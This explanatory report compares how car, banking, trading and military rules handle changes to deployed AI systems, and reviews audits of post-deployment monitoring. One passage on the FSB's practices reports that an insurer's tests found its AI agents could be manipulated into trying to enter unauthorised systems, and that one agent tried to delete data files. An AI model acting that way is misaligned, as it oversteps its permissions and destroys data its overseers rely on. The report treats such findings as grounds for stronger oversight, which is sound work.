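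In California, companies need separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles before they can test self-driving cars with a safety driver, test them without one, or deploy them to the public. Another state agency licenses paid rides. An applicant states the roads, speeds and conditions that the car can handle, and needs approval to extend them. The department can withdraw part of a permission, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Police in San Bruno could not ticket a car because it had no driver. A 2024 state law closed this gap, and since July 2026 officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice that its car broke a traffic rule. These notices give the regulator evidence of failures that do not cause a crash.

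Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than the human average in Waymo's crash comparisons, so a fleet could beat that average by a wide margin and still fail. Without mileage figures for careful and competent drivers, regulators will probably have to judge individual manoeuvres as well as crash rates. The Act also requires ministers to arrange monitoring of authorised cars and lets them suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

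### Guidance for bank models

US bank regulators issued their current guidance, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes validation as a critical check of a model's design, data, performance and limits by experts independent enough to challenge its developers. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model earlier if it takes compensating steps, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance lists out-of-time testing as one of several possible tests but doesn't require it.

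Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what later happened. If a model predicts that 4 per cent of 2,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 80 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 97. A count of 120 would exceed any sensible threshold, and the bank would then consider adjusting the model, recalibrating it or building a new one. The bank can't do this analysis until it knows the loans' outcomes.

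Ongoing monitoring can start sooner. The bank checks whether its products, customers, data or markets have changed since it built the model, and whether the model still performs as expected. For example, a lender that launches a phone app can notice a shift to younger applicants long before any of them default. The shift doesn't prove that the model is wrong, but it gives the bank something specific to investigate, and the bank can add a manual overlay in the meantime. Under the guidance, banks should also consider assumptions and data that several models share, because one change can make all of those models wrong at once.

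The guidance that SR 26-2 replaced called for banks to review each model at least once a year. SR 26-2 sets no interval and lets the frequency depend on the model and its importance. This is sensible in principle, because a year is far too long for a model that can fail within months and may be needlessly short for a stable one. But a bank can also choose a long interval without falling below any stated minimum. According to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, the guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

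Banks do not have to follow this guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms in its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking.

The definition of a model excludes two groups of systems that have featured in trading experiments and failures. One is rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so Knight Capital's order router would probably have fallen outside the definition even if Knight had been a bank. The other is generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can plan and carry out tasks. The definition therefore covers a bank's fraud classifier but not a trading agent built on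 a language model. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers have to sort out many of the concerns about such systems themselves. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use them.

Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, mostly to find out what banks are doing with it.

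On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI systems. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that validating a system once may be insufficient when its behaviour changes through model updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications. If a bank uses a supplier's model, the system can change even when the bank leaves its own software untouched. The National Law Review notes that existing suppliers may add AI functions or change the underlying model without any change to the contract.

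The risk can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose a bank uses an agent to draft refund letters and later lets it issue the refunds. The parameters are identical, but an error can now result in a wrong payment instead of just a bad draft. Under the framework, examiners should consider such changes in permissions. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists controls such as rate limits, kill switches and tested fallbacks, and notes that human oversight is weaker when people must approve a high volume of actions or have too little time to intervene. Examiners may expect more of systems whose errors are serious and hard to reverse. The framework creates no new requirements for banks, but they would be wise to prepare for examiners' questions on these points.

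### International and British guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published twelve voluntary practices for AI on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), they include assessing risk before and throughout use, testing performance regularly, and keeping human oversight in proportion to the risk. The report describes a life insurer whose tests showed that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

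The final version is stricter about agents than the June draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should now specify clearly when an agent must ask a person for approval. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning that agents' actions can change over time, especially when the agents are given new tools or prompts.

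The FSB's June draft was more concrete about drift. It advised firms to treat drift and near misses as reasons to reassess their controls, and to keep earlier versions of generative systems in case they need to revert. If a supplier controls the versions, the firm should use its contract to secure timely information and other safeguards. Knight's failure showed why the firm should also check that the old version still suits the current inputs.

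One bank in the draft's case studies takes a middle course between freezing its AI system and letting it learn freely. According to Mondaq, the system looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, which people review before the bank uses them. 75 per cent of the bank's card-fraud rules come from the system, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent from the same half-year in 2025. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of that fall was due to the system.

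British guidance carries more weight with supervisors than its American counterpart. The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It sets expectations for how banks identify, rank, govern, develop, use and independently validate models, and how they limit the damage when models perform badly. Banks should set performance limits, check models against them and revalidate models periodically. A limit is useful only if it is set beforehand, and the consultancy Jaywing reports that the regulator has found boards approving AI models without one.

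### Limits and halts in trading

EU law on trading algorithms is stricter than US guidance on bank models. A firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before first using it and before any substantial update. The tests check that the algorithm follows the exchange's rules, keeps working under stress and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also review and stress-test its systems every year, including with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months.

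Testing software with double the traffic shows whether it can cope with the volume, but not whether the designer's assumptions about what volume indicates still hold. Such an assumption was the weakness of the selling algorithm in the 2010 flash crash.

European firms must also set pre-trade limits, which block orders that are too large, too far from the current price or too numerous. Their monitoring must raise an alarm within five seconds, and they need a kill function that cancels all outstanding orders. Knight's system made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so if someone had stopped it as soon as a five-second alarm sounded, it would have made about 7,500 trades instead of 4 million.

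In the US, the market access rule that Knight broke requires brokers to check orders automatically against credit or capital limits before the orders reach an exchange. The rule mainly limits what an algorithm can send. US rules have no equally detailed general requirement to test each algorithm before use, although FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, recommends such tests.

Exchanges add circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large price move. If the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent from the previous day's close, US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020. Single shares have narrower limits. For most of the day, shares in most large companies can trade only within 5 per cent of their recent average price, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade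 between $38 and $42. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. European exchanges must also be able to halt or restrict trading.

Circuit breakers and pre-trade limits work even when nobody knows why an algorithm went wrong. They therefore protect against changes that nobody tested for, as long as the result is a sudden burst of orders or a large price move. They do not catch a credit model that gradually approves too many bad loans.

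### Rules for military AI

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, addresses changing conditions more directly than most civilian rules. The January 2023 version requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or request input from an operator.

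Changes made to the system after the initial operational tests need further testing. Software engineers rerun earlier tests, using automated tools where feasible, to check that an update hasn't weakened critical safety features. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, the weapon is tested again. Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A weapon may need a new review if its algorithms, missions or expected conditions differ substantially from those approved.

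Testers can include only the countermeasures they think of. If the enemy introduces new camouflage netting a month after the tests, nothing in the model's version history would prompt a retest, because the model has not changed. Someone has to notice the netting and decide that the approved conditions no longer hold.

The directive also concerns weapons, and seems not to cover software such as Maven that recommends targets for people to approve. In the Minab strike, the outdated record passed through planning tools and human reviewers before any weapon was launched. Testing the missile in full compliance with the directive would not have caught the outdated record.

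The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of its autonomous weapons policy since 2023. In July 2026, Tan was still calling for an update to its definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. However, the military has revised its separate doctrine on targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished version from April 2026 that foresees systems in which AI, rather than a person as at present, starts an action while a person monitors it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the military adopts this approach, people who now have to approve each action would instead have to notice errors in time to stop them.

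The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of release. According to War on the Rocks, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive some of the directive's tests, though it is not publicly known to have done so.

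A narrower Pentagon instruction, in effect since September 2026, requires a person to approve any change that AI makes to the code for safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers how developers write software and doesn't require them to retest a fielded recognition model when conditions change.

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from 2024, applies to military AI more broadly than weapons, so it could cover a planning tool as well as a missile. It requires project teams to apply the ministry's ethical principles, including reliability, throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The ministry itself judges whether the systems it uses meet these requirements.

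The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which it leaves to governments. Under the Act, the supplier of a credit-scoring system will have to monitor it after sale and have it reassessed after a substantial modification, but the supplier of a military target recogniser will have neither duty. International law still requires parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it does not specify when an existing weapon with a retrained model counts as new.

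### Updating fast or retesting first

The Pentagon argues for speed on the grounds that an adversary is adopting AI too, and that moving too slowly is riskier than using systems that behave imperfectly. Its targeting doctrine adds that future wars may move too fast for people to start each action. Evidence from Ukraine gives the argument some support, because a model that takes months to approve may be obsolete by the time it is deployed. The argument is milder in banking, where the FSB, as quoted by PYMNTS, counts weaker defences against cyber attacks among the risks of not adopting AI. The trade association GFMA (2026) wants the FSB's practices to remain flexible and not become prescriptive expectations, a position that would also save its members money.

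A War on the Rocks article argues that testing helps adoption, because soldiers learn not to trust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then they work around it. The article supports removing old barriers and speeding up security approvals, but argues that the Pentagon lacks the staff, computing power and independent tests to evaluate new models at the pace it has set. In May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office by roughly half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for reliable and controllable AI but named no office to ensure it and provided no money for it.

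The Pentagon has authorised eight suppliers of frontier models for its most secret networks. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 to assess a year, or about one every 11 days. With 30 days for each, they would be testing two or three at any time. Each model may also have dozens of military uses, with different ways of failing.

The two sides are also talking about different kinds of update. The 30-day deadline runs from a company's release of a model, regardless of battlefield conditions, and does not cover repairs to a drone's vision model that new camouflage has defeated. The case for speed is much stronger for such a repair, because soldiers already know that the current version fails and engineers can test the replacement against that camouflage. Those reasons do not justify skipping tests on a general-purpose model that replaces a working one. For urgent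 repairs, the directive's automated reruns of old tests, followed by release to a few units, would probably preserve most of the safety with a modest delay.

### Which duties respond to change

Regulators and armed forces mostly require new approval when the system itself changes, such as when a carmaker modifies a certified function, a trading firm substantially updates its algorithm or an army installs new software. A fixed model triggers none of these requirements, even when the roads, borrowers or enemy vehicles around it change. US self-certification, a bank's first validation and the legal review of a new weapon also establish quality at the start, and they become less informative as conditions change.

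The requirements that address changing conditions mostly concern monitoring. Outcomes analysis in banks is the most direct, because it compares a model's predictions with what later happened, though often too late for loans already made. UL 4600's indicators can reveal problems faster, since a car company can count within days how many buses its cars have passed illegally. The UN rules will make continuous monitoring compulsory for driverless cars in the countries that apply them. Their value for rare conditions will depend on whether manufacturers have to report how often the cars meet each hazard as well as how often they fail. Directive 3000.09 calls for testing against adaptive opponents, and no civilian rule described here includes change in the test as explicitly. However, the tests cover only the adaptations that testers can imagine.

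Monitoring also needs to lead to action when it finds a problem. US bank guidance describes the right checks in detail but lets the bank decide how to respond. Trading rules are cruder, but a limit blocks an order whether or not anyone agrees that the model has failed. California's power over permits falls between the two, since officials can remove a fleet from freeways while the company is still looking for the cause. Neither SR 26-2 nor Directive 3000.09 contains an automatic stop for a model whose accuracy has drifted below an agreed level. A bank or an army could write one into its own policy if it set the level before release and had enough recent cases with known correct answers to measure accuracy.

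## Audits and surveys of monitoring after deployment

Rules that address changing conditions mostly require organisations to monitor their own systems. Outsiders can rarely see whether they do, so they rely on audits and regulators' surveys. US auditors have asked directly about monitoring in defence. In finance, the headline results of the main British survey cover how firms use and understand AI. In driving, audits of the US road-safety regulator cover its investigations and recalls in general.

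### The GAO review of military AI

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits US federal agencies for Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, it reviewed how the Pentagon applies its principles for "Responsible AI". A 2021 memo sets out six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a binding instruction. A team can therefore ignore the memo without breaking a rule, although a weapon must still meet Directive 3000.09.

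GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon between June and August 2025 and asked each about one AI project. The projects included recognizing targets and processing surveillance data. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets.

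The six who had identified risks may have the better-run projects. Any target recogniser can be used on terrain or against camouflage that was missing from its training data, so a team that has found no risks may not have checked thoroughly enough.

The three "don't know" answers could be harmless, because Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage. But a team needs to plan monitoring early, because if a drone doesn't store its images, engineers cannot check later whether it recognised the right targets.

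The seven positive answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because they describe what officials expect to happen and because "continuous monitoring" can mean different things. One team might compare the system's outputs with confirmed targets, while another might only check that the software is running, which would miss concept drift. Knight Capital could truthfully have said that it monitored its order router, even though its staff did not act on the warning e-mails about it.

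The survey also covered only 10 projects, less than 3 per cent of the 378 AI projects that Pentagon officials had counted by February 2026, and they thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the 10 at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects giving that answer. GAO warns that the results do not represent the whole department.

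### The Pentagon's response

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is supposed to help teams apply the tenets. It had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council where parts of the department share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of the 10 organisations said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap.

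The division has only three people for 378 projects, but it does not monitor the systems itself. According to GAO, the department's plan leaves most of the practical work to the services and agencies. The vacancies mainly reduce the advice available to them, and officials told GAO that more access to expertise would help.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Its follow-through on staffing is in doubt because officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring of the office.

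Neither recommendation deals with monitoring directly. Even if the Pentagon wrote the charter and hired seven more people, the three officials might still not know whether anyone would monitor their systems. A stronger recommendation would have required every project to name the person responsible for monitoring and the results that would make that person withdraw the system.

### Cuts to the independent test office

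Monitoring needs a baseline. Unless someone measured how often a target recogniser missed tanks before soldiers received it, a count of missed tanks in the field cannot show whether the recogniser has got worse. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent source of such measurements.

Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes an earlier GAO audit of the office, published on 30 June 2026. Hegseth's order cut the office's authorised civilian posts by 76 per cent, from 126 to 30. By September 2025 the office had recovered to 45 positions, still 64 per cent below the original number. Other accounts put the cut at between about half and 74 per cent, probably because they count different groups of staff at different dates.

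The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one fiscal year, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee the others. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from 2.1 to 3.8. The increase in workload is probably larger, because Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support.

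Staff told GAO that they were now responsible for programmes outside their background and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare. This gap is serious for AI systems because jamming is one of the conditions that changed fastest in Ukraine. The office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track acquisition route, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

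GAO found a higher risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops, but it found no confirmed case. Such a case would be harder to find with fewer independent tests.

The office has also taken all its public reports off its website, including some that had been available for years, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A Pentagon official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. This concern is reasonable, but the law requires the office to publish its annual reports. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, also object that publication helps get critical faults fixed. The Pentagon could have withheld the most sensitive details and left the rest online.

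### What British financial firms report

The third joint survey of AI by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024), covered 118 firms. Of these, 75 per cent said they already used AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022, and another 10 per cent planned to within three years. Nearly half of those using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

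Outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, about twice the share in 2022, and this reliance on suppliers contributed to the lack of understanding. A lender that doesn't know which borrowers a supplier's model was trained on cannot easily tell when its own borrowers have become too different from them.

Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55 per cent of uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made some decisions alone but was supposed to leave critical or unclear cases to a person. That safeguard depends on the system detecting unclear cases, and a model can give wrong answers with high confidence after conditions change.

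The three largest suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model providers that firms named and 73 per cent of the cloud providers. If one of them released a faulty model update, many firms could make similar errors on the same day. Each firm's monitoring would detect only that firm's errors, so a regulator would have to combine the firms' reports to see the full size of the problem.

Some of these percentages are shares of firms and others are shares of AI uses. A bank with 100 AI systems counts once in the 75 per cent figure but 100 times in the 55 per cent figure, so a few large banks may dominate the second. The firms were also reporting on themselves to the authorities that supervise them, which gave them a reason to appear well run. A firm that had not noticed its model drifting could not have reported it.

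How well a firm understands its models is a poor measure of how well it monitors them. A bank can know exactly how its credit model works and never compare the predictions with later defaults. Another bank can barely understand its supplier's model and still notice within a month that false fraud alarms have doubled. The second bank would report only partial understanding but would probably detect drift sooner.

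The survey is also two years old, a long time given how quickly firms have adopted AI. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the Bank planned to run a fourth survey in 2026 and to refine its principles for managing model risk. It has also made AI adoption a priority in its regular discussions with firms.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected the accusation by Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. A copy of the Bank's April letter on RegAlert describes a forum in which regulators and firms examine their dependence on a few suppliers and the growing use of AI in credit and trading. Discussions there cannot show how many banks notice when a credit model drifts. Supervisors could find out by comparing banks' monitoring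 records, but none seems to have published such a review in 2026.

### Audits of the US road-safety regulator

Audits of NHTSA rely less on self-reporting, because auditors can compare the agency's files with its own procedures. In 2023, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that NHTSA's defects office often missed its own deadlines for investigations. The inspector general's 2018 audit criticised the agency's weak checks on the recall information that manufacturers supplied. Neither audit focused on driverless cars, and both came before the 2025 federal job cuts, which also affected NHTSA.

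Slow investigations are a particular problem with software that changes often. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving took 17 months to reach its second stage. If a company releases an update every month, the version under investigation could be 17 updates out of date by that point, and investigators would have to check whether the latest version still had the fault.

Software recalls also need a check on whether the fix works. For a mechanical defect, such as a faulty airbag, the share of cars repaired is a useful measure because many owners never visit a garage. A robotaxi company can install an update on every car within days, so that share soon reaches 100 per cent whether or not the update works. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the whole fleet had the update, and NHTSA opened its query into the repair only about a year later.

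To check such a repair quickly, NHTSA would need counts of encounters as well as violations, and staff who could examine the recordings and judge whether the company had counted correctly. No US auditor seems to have published an assessment of whether the agency has the data and expertise to do this.

Auditors have even less to examine in Britain, because its full system for authorising and monitoring automated cars is not yet in force. They could review the preparations, but not how well the monitoring works.

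### Whether the sectors can be compared

The table gives the closest available evidence on monitoring in each sector.

| | Defence | Finance | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 10 Pentagon AI projects | 118 British financial firms | NHTSA's investigations and recalls |
| Source of the answers | One official for each project | The firms themselves | The agency's files and staff |
| Date | Survey in summer 2025 | Published in 2024 | Published in 2018 and 2023 |
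| Closest question to monitoring | Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs? | How well does the firm understand its AI? | Does the agency investigate on time and check recall data? |
| Result | Seven yes, three did not know | Nearly half only partly | Investigations often late, checks weak |

These results cannot be used to rank the sectors by how well they monitor AI. The Pentagon's seven positive answers out of 10 are not comparable with the British banks' figure, which measures something else. The driving audits examined a regulator, not the companies that run the cars, and those companies may monitor their cars closely without publishing the results. The sectors also differ in openness, so an armed force that lets auditors publish its weaknesses can look worse than a private company that has never had to answer the same questions.

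To compare the sectors fairly, auditors would need to draw a random sample of deployed systems from each and ask, for every system, when someone last compared its outputs with correct answers and what happened as a result. With 100 systems from each sector, they could usually tell a sector that had checked 30 per cent of its systems in the past year from one that had checked 50 per cent.

Auditors would also have to ask for the records behind each answer. A lender should be able to produce dated predictions and the loans' outcomes, and a robotaxi company should have recordings of how its cars handled particular hazards. An army may not have confirmed what many of the targets it attacked actually were. Its auditors should then record the system's accuracy as unknown, even if officials monitor the outputs constantly.
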